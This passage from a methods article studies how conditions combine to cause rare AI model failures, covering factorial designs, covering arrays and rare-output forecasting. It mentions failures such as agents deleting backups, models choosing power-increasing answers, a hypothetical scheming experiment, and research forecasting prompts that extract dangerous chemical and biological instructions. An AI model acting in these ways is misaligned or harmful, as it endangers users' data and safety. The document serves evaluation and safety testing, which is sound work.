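| Strongest combinations first | 65.2% | 67.6% |
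| Pairwise covering array, average of 64 designs | 52.7% | 57.1% |
| Random | 43.2% | 43.7% |

The learned order ranks the 400 combinations by how often the other models failed on them, using images that were not in the test. It worked about as well as an order learned from the same model. Its advantage over testing the strongest combinations first was 14.8 percentage points for Qwen2.5-VL and 12.6 for Qwen3-VL, and both intervals excluded zero after a Bonferroni correction. Of the questions that passed all 25 tests in the learned order, 7.5% for Qwen2.5-VL and 6.5% for Qwen3-VL failed on other combinations, compared with 12.3% and 10.1% when the strongest combinations were tested first.

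A *pairwise covering array* is a set of tests that includes every pair of levels from any two factors. Here the factors are the type of image change, its strength, the type of text change and its strength. With five types of image change and five types of text change, the array needs at least 25 tests. If a question failed whenever two particular levels occurred together, such as blur and character errors at any strength, every covering array would find that failure.

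The arrays missed an average of 43% to 47% of the affected questions, so no pair of levels always caused a failure in the questions they missed. Those failures depended on the particular combination of types and strengths. Their order is above two when counted over these four factors, although only two inputs were changed. As in the cancer study, the order depends on how the experimenter lists the factors.

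Learning the order requires a complete set of results from earlier models. Collecting them for the Qwen comparison would take about 330,000 to 350,000 model calls, while using the order on 300 new questions takes about 13,000, including the single-change tests. The method therefore suits a team that tests successive model versions and already has these results.

It also ranks combinations by where earlier models failed. If a new model has a new kind of weakness, the combinations that reveal it may come near the end of the list, and 25 tests would miss them. A team could reserve some tests for randomly chosen combinations. For rare failures, the ranking would also be unreliable because it would be based on few past failures.

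### From wrong colors to unsafe actions

The four models in *M3-Test* are small, with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters. Duan and colleagues also found joint failures in GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, at rates of 122 to 194 per 1,000 joint tests. In the same study, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model had 20% to 29% fewer joint failures than the 8-billion-parameter version, though each model had its own set of questions. Neither study tested the largest current models.

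The failures were also ordinary mistakes, such as naming the wrong color. Qwen2.5-VL answered more than a quarter of the unchanged questions incorrectly, so a small change may have been enough to reverse many of its correct answers. An agent that almost never deletes a backup may be much farther from failing, and changes may combine differently to cause its failures.

The greatest difference from the case of rare, random failures is in the decoding. All four models always chose the most probable token, so one run was nearly enough to determine the result in each cell. If an agent acts randomly, finding the interaction order within one scenario takes many repeats of that scenario. Detecting a twofold two-way interaction requires 261 failures, which would take about 26,000 runs of a single scenario at a failure rate of 1%. Spreading the runs over 100 scenarios would take only about 260 runs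 of each, but the test would then detect only the average interaction, which is zero in the example with questions A and B.

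## Forecasting rare outputs from their probabilities

Counting failures becomes impractical when they are rare enough. If an agent fails once in 100,000 runs of a cell, a team needs about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. After 10,000 runs, the team will probably have seen none, and so couldn't tell this failure rate from one of 1 in 10 billion.

But if the failure is a specific piece of text, a team can calculate its probability from the model's token probabilities without waiting for it to appear. Suppose the command that deletes a backup is five tokens long, and the tokens have probabilities of 1%, 10%, 50%, 20% and 10%, each given the tokens before it. The probability of the whole command is the product, 1 in 100,000. The team can get all five numbers from one pass through the model, with the command appended to the prompt. It can therefore compare cells even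 if no run in any of them fails.

### From 1,000 prompts to 90,000

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a prompt's *elicitation probability* as the probability that it produces a particular behavior. They used it to forecast failures among many more prompts than they had tested. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts meant to extract instructions for making it. The researchers calculated the probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both would answer each prompt with one fixed sentence of instructions.

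Much of the risk comes from a few prompts, so the forecast uses only the ten highest probabilities in the evaluation set:

1. Convert each probability $p$ to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$.
2. For the ten highest scores, fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
3. Extend the line. The forecast for the highest score among $n$ prompts is the point where this share is $1/n$, so that $\ln(1/n) = a\psi + b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the slope and intercept.

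On such a line, every tenfold increase in $n$ divides $-\ln p$ by the same factor. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a probability of at least $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 again for each further tenfold increase gives a forecast of $10^{-2.67}$ (0.2%) for the worst of 10,000 prompts and $10^{-1.78}$ (1.7%) for the worst of 100,000.

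The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, which gives a straight line on these axes.

They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with the results for much larger sets. The table shows the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low. The second row uses the probability of a key word in the sentence, given the words before it.

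| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Normal distribution fitted to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one failure if each prompt runs once | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, but 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The line underestimated the probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the normal distribution. Forecasts from larger evaluation sets were more accurate, and 86% of those that extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

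Jones and colleagues also varied a model's standing instructions and measured the probability that it would choose a misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question, such as one that increased its power. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for forecasts that used a normal distribution. The errors were 14 and 18 points when no instructions in the evaluation set had pushed the probability above 50%, which is when a developer needs a forecast.

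No test extrapolated by more than a factor of about 1,000, while deployed models answer billions of prompts a day. The evaluation and deployment prompts in the tests also came from the same source. If real users send different kinds of prompts, a good fit to the evaluation prompts doesn't help forecast failures in deployment.

### Importance sampling

The first research on such small probabilities in language models studied randomness in the inputs rather than in the sampling of outputs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often models that always output the most probable token would produce a given token on random inputs. The models had one, two or four layers, and the target tokens had true probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, measured with 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method could use only 65,536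 model calls, too few for plain sampling to find most targets even once.

*Importance sampling* draws from a modified distribution in which failures are common, then corrects for the change. If $p(x)$ is the original probability of $x$ and $q(x)$ the modified one,

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = E_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[x \text{ fails}]\right],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose an agent fails once in 100,000 runs, and the modification makes every failing output 50,000 times as probable. Half of the modified runs now fail, and each failure counts as only 1/50,000. With 50 failures in 100 runs, the estimate is again 1 in 100,000, with a standard error of 10%. Plain counting would need about 10 million runs for the same precision. In practice the boost differs between outputs, and a few failures with large weights can dominate the estimate.

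Wu and Hilton tried two versions of importance sampling. The first changes the probability of each input token separately, according to how much that token raises the target's score on average. The second takes a random walk through complete inputs and can find tokens that work only in combination. The first worked better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations. A search guided by separate effects can miss such combinations, as it can in a factorial experiment.

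*Activation extrapolation* runs ordinary inputs rather than searching for failing ones. It records the model's internal activations just before the output, fits a distribution to them, and calculates how much of that distribution lies where the target token would score highest. The better of two versions, *quadratic logit decomposition*, splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent, which turns $n$ real activations into $n^2$ artificial ones.

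Both importance sampling methods were more accurate than both extrapolation methods. But importance sampling has to find examples of the failure, which is sometimes impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular hash, although the probability of that hash is easy to calculate by treating the output as random.

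In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to complete answers. They fixed the prompt and made harmful answers more probable by adding a vector to the model's internal activations. A judge model labeled the answers, so the method could detect failures without a fixed wording. On 313 harmful requests, the estimates matched those from plain sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples.

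Their results also show that checking only one answer per request can miss many harmful outputs. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most probable token. When it ran 10,000 times per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. The published comparison leaves out requests with no harmful answer in 10,000 runs, so it can't confirm the smallest estimates, one of which is 5 in a trillion.

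### Splitting a rare failure into likelier steps

A team can also estimate a rare event as a product of more common ones. If $s$ is a score that measures how close a case is to failure, and failure means reaching level $L_K$, then

$$\Pr(s \ge L_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \Pr(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1}),$$

where $L_0$ is low enough to include every case. Five steps with a probability of 10% each give 1 in 100,000. With 1,000 independent draws at each step, the standard error is about 21% of the estimate. The same 5,000 draws without splitting would have a 95% chance of containing no failure.

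*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies this method to Wu and Hilton's models and targets. It uses the margin between the target token's score and the highest score of any other token. At each level, the method discards activations whose margin is below the threshold, copies the rest, and moves the copies at random without letting their margins fall below it.

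Importance sampling often found no input that triggered the rarest targets, so it estimated their probability as zero. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided zeros but gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest targets, because it treats uncorrelated parts as independent, which they need not be.

The original scoring rule also hid some of this. If $r$ is the true probability divided by the estimate, Wu and Hilton's penalty is $r - \ln r - 1$. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7 and one ten times too high costs 1.4, while an estimate of zero has no finite penalty. They therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a team facing a real failure wouldn't know. Parulekar and Liu replace the penalty with

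$$\int_q^{\hat q} \frac{t-q}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt,$$

where $q$ is the true probability and $\hat q$ the estimate. The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the penalty finite at zero. With $\alpha = 1.5$, overestimates and underestimates by the same factor cost about the same, and a larger $\alpha$ makes underestimates more expensive. Each target also gets a weight so that an error by a given factor counts about equally at every level of rarity.

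Which method is best depends on $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1.5$, splitting had the lowest penalty on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. At $\alpha = 2$, quadratic logit decomposition was better because it rarely underestimates. A team deciding whether to release an agent may prefer that bias, but it can distort a comparison between cells.

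Splitting draws activations from a fitted distribution, which may have the wrong tails, and some of those activations may not correspond to any real text. The reference values are also uncertain, since a target with a probability of 1 in a billion should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, split partly written answers instead. Their method pauses generation at intervals and groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in failure. It then copies answers in small promising groups and drops some from large ones. Each group keeps its total weight, so the estimate is correct on average even if the grouping is poor.

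On one story prompt, a small model produced a toxic continuation about once in 80,000 runs. With 14,336 samples, plain sampling would find none 84% of the time, while the best version of the new method returned zero in only 3% of trials. Its estimates still had a standard deviation 1.6 times their average, but it needed a little under half as many samples as plain sampling for the same precision. The published standard deviations imply that Angell and colleagues' method was less precise than plain sampling on this prompt. The savings from these methods depend on the task.

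### Probability as the outcome of a factorial experiment

None of these studies uses such probabilities to measure interactions between experimental factors. The design described here is a proposal.

A team would use the same scenarios in every cell and calculate the log probability of the failing output for each scenario in each cell. When failures are rare, the log probability is almost equal to the log odds, so the team can use it to calculate each scenario's interaction contrast as before.

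Suppose the probability of the failing command is $10^{-7}$ with neither of two conditions, $10^{-6}$ with either one, and $10^{-4}$ with both. If the two effects multiplied, the probability with both would be $10^{-5}$, so the interaction is tenfold, or 2.3 in log odds. Four passes through the model are enough to find this interaction, while detecting it by counting failures, with 80% power, would take about 18 million runs in each of the four cells.

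Exact probabilities remove the randomness between repeats, but scenarios still differ. With three two-level factors, the average contrast over $J$ scenarios has variance $(\tau_d^2 + 8\sigma_e^2)/J$, where $\tau_d^2$ is again the variance of the true contrasts and $\sigma_e$ is the standard error of each log probability. For a fixed text, $\sigma_e$ is essentially zero. The table shows how many scenarios are needed to detect an average twofold three-way interaction with 80% power.

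| Standard deviation of contrasts between scenarios | Exact probabilities | Standard error of 0.5 in each log probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (a factor of 2.7) | 17 | 50 |
| 2.3 (a factor of 10) | 87 | 120 |
| 4.6 (a factor of 100) | 347 | 380 |

Even the 347 scenarios in the last row require only 2,776 passes through the model for all eight cells. Counting failures that occur once in 100,000 runs on average would take about 105 million runs.

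The spread between scenarios could be large. Angell and colleagues reworded each request 25 times without changing its meaning. The estimated probability that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer to one request was 1.4 in 10 million for the original wording and 1.4 in 1,000 for the worst rewording. A difference like this adds to $\tau_d^2$ only if it varies between cells.

Separate contrasts for each scenario would also reveal opposite interactions like those of questions A and B, without any repeats.

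The average log probability can still hide the most dangerous scenarios. Suppose a cell contains 100 scenarios, each with a failure probability of 1 in a billion, and combining three conditions raises one of them to 1%. The cell's failure rate rises 100,000-fold, to 1 in 10,000, but the average log probability rises by only 0.16, equivalent to a factor of 1.17. The team should also compare the cells' average probabilities and examine the scenarios with the highest probabilities.

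If the failure has no fixed wording, the team has to estimate each probability by sampling, and most of the advantage disappears. The tenfold to twentyfold savings that Angell and colleagues report would reduce the 105 million runs to between 5 and 10 million. The saving on Liu and colleagues' story prompt would reduce them to almost 50 million.

Bias in the estimates cancels in the contrast if every estimate is too high by the same factor, but not if the error grows with rarity, as with quadratic logit decomposition. For example, true probabilities of $10^{-9}$, $10^{-7}$, $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-5}$ have no interaction in log odds, but a method that estimates the first as $10^{-8}$ and the others correctly would produce a false tenfold interaction. An estimate of zero would again leave the contrast without a finite value.

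### Failures without a fixed wording

The probability of one sentence is usually much lower than the probability of the failure, because the model could express the same thing in many ways. The sentence can still be used to compare cells if it accounts for the same share of failures in each. But a deadline might make an agent more likely to delete the backup and also lead it to use a shorter command, so that the probability of the longer command falls while the probability of deletion rises.

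Some evidence suggests that fixed texts are useful substitutes. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, found that the average probability of a reference solution predicts how often a model solves mathematics problems. They compared averages over problems for models of different sizes, so the result doesn't show that a fixed text would track failures equally well across the cells of an experiment. Jones and colleagues checked their method on a smaller scale by sampling up to 500 answers per prompt and counting those that contained a key word. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

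The probability of a failure is harder to calculate for an agent's run. The agent may search files, read a database and write out its reasoning before it deletes anything, and many different sequences lead to the same deletion. The team needs the total probability of all these sequences, which it can't get from the probability of any single output. It could calculate the probability of the delete command from a fixed point in a recorded run, but that ignores how the conditions affect the chance of reaching that point.

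Angell and colleagues suggest extending importance sampling to conversations by simulating the user and multiplying the weights from all turns. They haven't tested this, and the combined weight would become less stable with every turn. If the logarithm of each turn's weight has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the turns are independent, the logarithm of the combined weight has a standard deviation of 2.2 after 20 turns, so one standard deviation changes the combined weight by a factor of about 9.

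All these methods also need access that many testers lack. Calculating the probability of a fixed text requires the model's token probabilities, and the methods that read or change internal activations require its weights.

### A line fitted in one cell

Forecasting adds the assumption that the tail continues in the same shape. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes how this can fail when a small share $\epsilon$ of cases belongs to a separate group with much higher risk. If an evaluation has $m$ cases and deployment has $N$, the probability that the group is absent from the evaluation but present in deployment is

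$$(1-\epsilon)^m\left[1-(1-\epsilon)^N\right].$$

If one case in 10,000 is dangerous, there is a 90% chance that an evaluation of 1,000 cases contains no dangerous cases while a deployment of 100,000 contains at least one. When this happens, the ten highest scores in the evaluation all come from ordinary cases. Even if those scores lay exactly on a straight line, they would give no information about the dangerous group.

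In a factorial experiment, such a group may exist only in the cell where all three conditions hold. A team that fits a line in each of the other seven cells and predicts the eighth from their slopes assumes that the conditions don't create a new kind of failure together. The team needs to test scenarios in the eighth cell, and enough of them to include the vulnerable ones. If one scenario in 10,000 is vulnerable there, the team needs about 30,000 scenarios for a 95% chance of including at least one, however precisely it can calculate the probability for each.

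## When failures may be called low-order

Only a study that could have found a high-order interaction can support the claim that failures are low-order. The table applies this test to the studies of combined conditions. The detectable ratios are calculated from published counts or assumed failure rates, with all runs treated as independent.

| Study | How common the outcome was | Data | Highest order examined | Smallest interaction detectable with 80% power |
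|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots on cancer questions | 9.8% | 125 failures | 3 | Ratio of about 4 |
| Agents, urgency and missing constraints | Up to 55% in a cell | 150 runs per cell | 3 | None in log odds, because four cells cannot fail |
| Scheming with six factors (hypothetical) | 3% | 192 expected failures | 4 | Ratio of 5 at order three, 25 at order four |
| Identity labels | Ratings, not failures | 10,000 personas per model | 2 | Between 0.5 and 1 standard deviation |
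| Image and text changes | 0.4% to 0.5% of joint conditions | About 1,100 failures per model | 4, counting type and strength separately | Not applicable, because one run nearly settles a cell |

The studies of repeated runs, hierarchical models and forecasting are missing because they tested no interaction directly.

Only the study of image and text changes could reliably have found high-order failures, because it ran every combination on models with almost no randomness. It did find some. Its pairwise tests missed these failures, and no pair of levels always caused them. The cancer study's result (P = .57) doesn't settle whether it had high-order failures.

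### Fifty failures and a four-way truth

Suppose an experiment has four two-level factors, and the odds of failure depend on one main effect, one two-way, one three-way and one four-way interaction, each with a ratio of four, so the true order is four. If failure rates are similar in all cells, the standard error of a k-way interaction is $2^k/\sqrt{D}$ for $D$ failures. This error doubles with each order, while the effect stays at $\ln 4 = 1.39$. With 50 failures, the main effect is 4.9 standard errors from zero, and the three-way interaction is only 1.2.

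The table shows the power to detect each effect at the 5% level. The last column gives the chance that neither the three-way nor the four-way interaction is significant, ignoring false positives in other tests.

| Failures | Main effect | Two-way | Three-way | Four-way | Nothing found above order two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 79% | 28% | 11% | 6% | 84% |
| 50 | 99.8% | 69% | 23% | 9% | 70% |
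| 65 | >99.9% | 80% | 29% | 11% | 64% |
| 261 | >99.9% | >99.9% | 80% | 29% | 14% |
| 1,045 | >99.9% | >99.9% | >99.9% | 80% | <0.1% |

If a hundred teams each ran this experiment and saw 50 failures, about 70 would report that failures depend on at most two conditions. Someone reviewing their papers would count this agreement as replication.

Effects this large make the failure rates unequal, which raises the number of failures needed. If the four effects share their factors (A, A×B, A×B×C and A×B×C×D), the odds of failure in the riskiest cell are about 13 times those in the safest. The number of failures needed for 80% power then rises from 16, 65, 261 and 1,045 to roughly 30, 119, 477 and 1,908, respectively. Detecting each order still takes four times as many failures as detecting the one below it.

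Some standard advice on choosing a statistical model makes the problem worse. Walwyn and colleagues describe a procedure from a textbook by Bailey that starts with every interaction in the model, removes the highest orders first and stops at the smallest model the data support. With 50 failures, a team following it would drop both the three-way and the four-way interaction about 70% of the time. The final model would look like a finding about the agent, but it would largely reflect the number of failures.

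### The reported order as a function of failures

A team can test for this pattern by checking whether the order it reports rises with the number of failures. It would analyze a random sixteenth of its runs in each cell, then a quarter, then all of them, and record which orders are significant each time. Averaging over a few hundred random subsets makes the results from the smaller samples less erratic. In the example above, a team with 1,045 failures would usually report order two from a sixteenth of its data, order three from a quarter and order four from all of it.

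If the order is still rising at the full sample size, the team has no reason to think it would stop rising with more data. If the team had collected only 261 failures, it would probably have reported order three just as confidently.

A level curve is harder to interpret. If no interaction above order two exists, tests of higher orders will be significant in about 5% of cases at every sample size. But a curve can also stay level because all the samples are too small. For example, the power to detect the four-way interaction rises only from 6% to 11% between 16 and 65 failures. The minimum detectable effect for the next order should therefore be reported with the curve. A level curve is evidence for a low order only over the range where the design could have detected an interaction large enough to matter.

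If chance has made the three-way estimate too small in the full sample, it will tend to be too small in subsets of that sample as well, so fresh runs are a better test. With very large samples, the curve can rise because even trivial interactions become significant. A team should plot the estimates and their intervals along with the orders, since a rising order is no reason to abandon a simple description if the new interactions are tiny.

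The same comparison works across published studies. If papers with few failures report main effects and papers with many failures report interactions, the difference may come from the number of failures sampled rather than from the models.

### A model with no place for the interaction

Even a large study will find only low-order effects if its statistical model has no high-order terms. Weihrauch, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology*, tested GPT-5 on microscope slides, which are too large for a prompt and so were supplied as patches. The main experiment used 934 questions from five benchmarks and tested all 36 combinations of four patch sizes, three magnifications and three numbers of patches. On cancer types, the best configuration reached 43.9% accuracy, compared with 15.1% for the usual protocol.

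The researchers used an analysis of variance, which divides the variation in accuracy among the factors and their interactions. They included two-way interactions but no three-way interaction, "to obtain more stable estimates of main effects".

Each benchmark supplies one accuracy figure for each of the 36 combinations, which gives 35 degrees of freedom. The main effects use 7 and the two-way interactions use 16. The three-way interaction would need the remaining 12, so it can't be separated from noise in the unexplained variation. That variation was 12% of the total for identifying organs, 20% for cancer types, 40% for one set of slide questions and 80% for grading prostate cancer. Weihrauch and colleagues attribute the two largest shares to the difficulty and variety of the tasks. They may be right, but a three-way interaction could also leave this much variation unexplained.

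Their conclusions don't depend on its absence, because they used the analysis to rank the factors rather than to test significance, and they checked a chosen configuration on other models and new slides. Determining the order of the effects would require repeated runs, or a model of the answers to individual questions instead of the 36 averages.

Other studies also stop at two-way interactions. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) tests all 28 two-way interactions among eight design choices for systems that look up documents before answering, but none of the 56 three-way interactions. The paper warns that even some two-way estimates are imprecise, with 167 configurations and one to seven runs per cell.

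### Half of the cells

Leaving out cells can give a high-order interaction a low-order name. The trial of feedback reports by Wright-Hughes and colleagues, called ENACT, used 32 of the 64 combinations of six changes. Code the two levels of each factor as −1 and +1, and suppose the design contains only the cells in which the six codes multiply to +1:

$$ABCDEF = +1.$$

Multiplying both sides by $AB$ gives $AB = CDEF$, because any code squared is 1. In every cell of the experiment, the two-way interaction of A and B has the same sign as the four-way interaction of the other factors, so the data can estimate only their sum. Statisticians call such effects *aliased*. Each three-way interaction is likewise aliased with another three-way interaction.

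The primary analysis of ENACT included all main effects, all two-way interactions and a preselected half of the three-way interactions, and Walwyn and colleagues list the aliases. If C, D, E and F had a strong four-way interaction and A and B had none, the effect would still have appeared in this analysis as an interaction between A and B. More participants would have made the estimate more precise but would not have corrected this error.

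The half fraction suited ENACT's purpose, which was to choose promising changes for later trials. The outcome was also much more informative than a rare failure, since each participant rated their intention to act on a scale from −3 to +3. Even so, power fell quickly as interaction order rose. The researchers randomized 1,241 participants but excluded many entries because some people had taken part repeatedly, which left 638. The smallest detectable effect, calculated from that number, was about 0.22 standard deviations for a main effect, 0.44 for a two-way interaction and 0.89 for a three-way interaction.

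Running the missing half would separate the aliases. In those cells the six codes multiply to −1, so $AB = -CDEF$. The estimated contrast for $AB$ therefore keeps its sign in the new cells if A and B interact, and reverses if the four-way interaction was responsible. A team that has found an apparent two-way interaction in a half fraction can test its order by running the other 32 cells, which doubles the size of the experiment.

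### A three-way result made of two-way effects

A badly defined contrast can also make the order look too high. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, gave five OpenAI models 164 programming problems under 27 kinds of prompt. The prompts varied the output format (free text, JSON or XML), the persona (none, a developer or a senior expert) and the urgency (none, moderate or an emergency). For each combination of all three, the researchers subtracted the effects of the separate constraints from the effect of the whole combination:

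$$I = (Y_{fpu} - Y_0) - (Y_f - Y_0) - (Y_p - Y_0) - (Y_u - Y_0),$$

where $Y_0$ is the share of problems solved without constraints and the other subscripts show which constraints the prompt contained. They call $I$ the three-way interaction. For GPT-4o-mini it averaged −7.6 percentage points, and for GPT-4o −4.2 points.

The formula subtracts only the separate effects, so every two-way interaction remains in the result:

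$$I = I_{fp} + I_{fu} + I_{pu} + I_{fpu}.$$

Only the last term is a three-way interaction. The published tables contain enough averages to calculate each term separately. In that calculation, the −7.6 points for GPT-4o-mini consist of about −10.0 for format × urgency, +1.3 for format × persona, +1.1 for persona × urgency and almost nothing for the three-way interaction. For GPT-4o, the three-way interaction is about +1.2 points, opposite in sign to the published −4.2.

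GPT-4o-mini solved 73.8% of the problems with no constraints. A structured format alone raised this to 80.2% on average, and urgency alone to 82.6%. If the two gains simply added, the model would solve 89.0% with both constraints, but it solved only about 79% with both and no persona. A developer who believed the three-way account might remove the persona and expect the loss to disappear, but under the two-way account this would hardly help.

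The separation doesn't prove that the three-way interaction is zero. If results in different cells were independent, the interaction's standard error would be about 6 points, and the smallest detectable interaction would be about 17 points. Using the same problems in every cell reduces the error, but the amount can't be calculated from the tables. Jadhav and colleagues report significance tests, but each compares two prompts, and none tests an interaction. One compares the best single constraint with the worst triple, which exaggerates the difference.

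### A large three-way interaction in tool use

The strongest published evidence against a general low-order rule comes from agents that use tools. In *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, Shi, Pang and Li (2026) compared two ways of offering an agent the same actions, either as named tools with structured arguments, following the Model Context Protocol (MCP), or as typed commands. They separately varied how the interface describes the actions, the format in which the agent must answer, and how the interface reports results. For the Qwen3-14B model in a simulated web shop, the three-way interaction was 37.8 percentage points for admission, the share of readable actions that were valid in the current situation.

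The experiment used 338 situations from three environments. A model responded to each situation eight times under each of the eight interface combinations, at a temperature of 0.6, for a total of 21,632 responses. If the situations were divided equally among the 18 pairings of model and environment, each pairing would have about 19 situations and about 150 responses per interface combination.

The strength of the evidence depends on details the paper doesn't give. It reports no interval for the 37.8 points, and it doesn't state whether the signed sum of the eight cells was divided by four, as in Yates's formulas. With 150 independent responses per cell, the standard error of the undivided sum is at most 11.5 points, which would put the estimate at least 3.3 standard errors from zero. If the sum was divided, the standard error is at most 2.9 points, and the estimate is at least 13 standard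 errors from zero.

But responses to the same situation are not independent. If the correlation between them were 0.5 and none of the shared error cancelled across cells, the undivided estimate would be only 1.5 standard errors from zero. Shi and colleagues also present this interaction as an example from a figure covering 18 pairings and two outcomes, or 36 estimates. Choosing the most striking of these calls for a Bonferroni threshold of about 3.2 standard errors.

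Admission is further complicated because it excludes responses that the interface couldn't read. In a household simulation, changing only the answer format raised the share of unreadable responses from Qwen3-32B from 1% to 87%. At that rate, about 20 of a cell's 150 responses would remain, and they may be unusual. The web shop results could have a milder version of this problem, and part of the interaction would then reflect which responses were readable.

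These doubts concern the size of one estimate, but the study shows that a full factorial design with 150 responses per cell can detect large three-way interactions when the outcome is common. In complete runs in the web shop, about one in nine of Qwen3-14B's attempted actions failed. If the outcome had occurred in only 1% of responses, the same design would have produced about 12 failures, and 80% power would have required a three-way ratio above 600. The study would then almost certainly have reported main effects at most.

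Main effects were important here too. In the household simulation, the answer format alone changed Qwen3-32B's share of unreadable responses by 84.4 percentage points.

### The case for presuming a low order

Many experimenters rely on the *hierarchical ordering principle*, which gives more weight to low-order effects because high-order ones are often small. Some results on language models fit this principle. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) trained small models with different combinations of five design changes and found that the large gains mostly combined. In the pathology study, the interaction of patch size and magnification explained more than 5% of the variation on three of the five benchmarks, but never more than 14%.

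Medical researchers have presumed that treatments do not interact so that their trials need fewer patients. Walwyn and colleagues trace this tradition to Richard Peto, who in 1978 promised "two independent answers for the price of one". The ISIS-2 trial, for example, tested aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug on 17,187 heart patients. The researchers assumed that the drugs did not interact, which let them use every patient to estimate both effects. They later wrote that the effects appeared additive, but they gave no details of a test.

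Simple models also predict better when data are scarce. Leaving out an interaction of size $L$ causes a squared error of $L^2$ in that contrast, while estimating it causes an average squared error of $SE^2$, so leaving it out is better whenever $L$ is smaller than the standard error. With 50 failures, the standard error of a three-way interaction is 1.13 in log odds, which corresponds to a ratio of about 3.1. A team would then forecast more accurately by ignoring any three-way interaction with a smaller ratio, even if it knows that the interaction exists.

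This argument justifies using a low-order model, but it isn't evidence that the failures are low-order. The threshold of 3.1 depends only on the number of failures. With 5,000 failures it would be 1.12, and the same team should then use a more complex model of the same agent.

### What software faults can and cannot show

The best empirical argument for the presumption comes from ordinary software. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) summarizes Kuhn and colleagues' analyses of fault reports. Tests covering every pair of parameter values could detect over 70% of the faults, and tests covering every triple about 90%. Another study found that tests of all six-way combinations would detect nearly all faults. Most faults thus involve one or two parameters, and few involve more than six.

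Such regularity reduces the number of tests needed. Qin and colleagues describe a system with 34 valid configurations of operating system, browser, network and database, where nine tests can cover every valid pair of values.

The savings depend on the fault appearing whenever its conditions hold. If a language model fails in only 1% of runs with a pair of conditions, and one of the nine tests contains that pair, a single pass through the tests misses the failure 99% of the time. Running each of the nine tests 299 times, the number per cell calculated for the scheming experiment, would take 2,691 runs.

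The record also counts how many parameter values together trigger a fault, which is different from the order of a statistical interaction. A two-parameter fault, for example, is triggered by a particular pair of values. Language model failures often have no such pair. Instead, conditions raise or lower the probability of failure, and the same combination may fail for one question and pass for another. In the study of image and text changes, pair-covering tests missed almost half of the affected questions on average, compared with less than 30% of recorded software faults, even though the models had almost no randomness.

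Fault reports may overrepresent low-order faults, because people report the faults they encounter. If each option has two values and is set at random, a fault that needs two particular values appears in a quarter of configurations, and one that needs six appears in 1 in 64. Someone who tries 20 random configurations has a 99.7% chance of encountering the two-way fault but a 27% chance of encountering the six-way one. It is unclear how much this distorts the record, because a program in long use runs in many configurations.

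Language models may also fail differently from conventional software because of how they are built. Programmers write explicit conditions, and a single condition rarely involves many variables. A language model computes each token from the whole prompt, so nothing in its construction limits a failure to a few features of the input. Whether training tends to produce such a limit anyway is an open question that can't be answered from the software fault record. The record is still a reasonable guide to which combinations to test first. But even in conventional software, testing triples misses about one fault in ten, which matters if a missed fault can do serious damage, such as deleting backups.

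### Three kinds of positive evidence

An equivalence test turns the burden of proof around. The team first states the largest interaction that it would regard as negligible, such as a ratio of two in either direction. It then claims equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between 1/2 and 2. (A 90% interval gives a 5% error rate because the true ratio can lie beyond only one of the limits.) If the true interaction is zero, 80% power requires the limit to be 1.645 + 1.282 = 2.93 standard errors from zero. For a k-way interaction,

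$$D \approx \frac{2.93^2 \cdot 4^k}{(\ln 2)^2},$$

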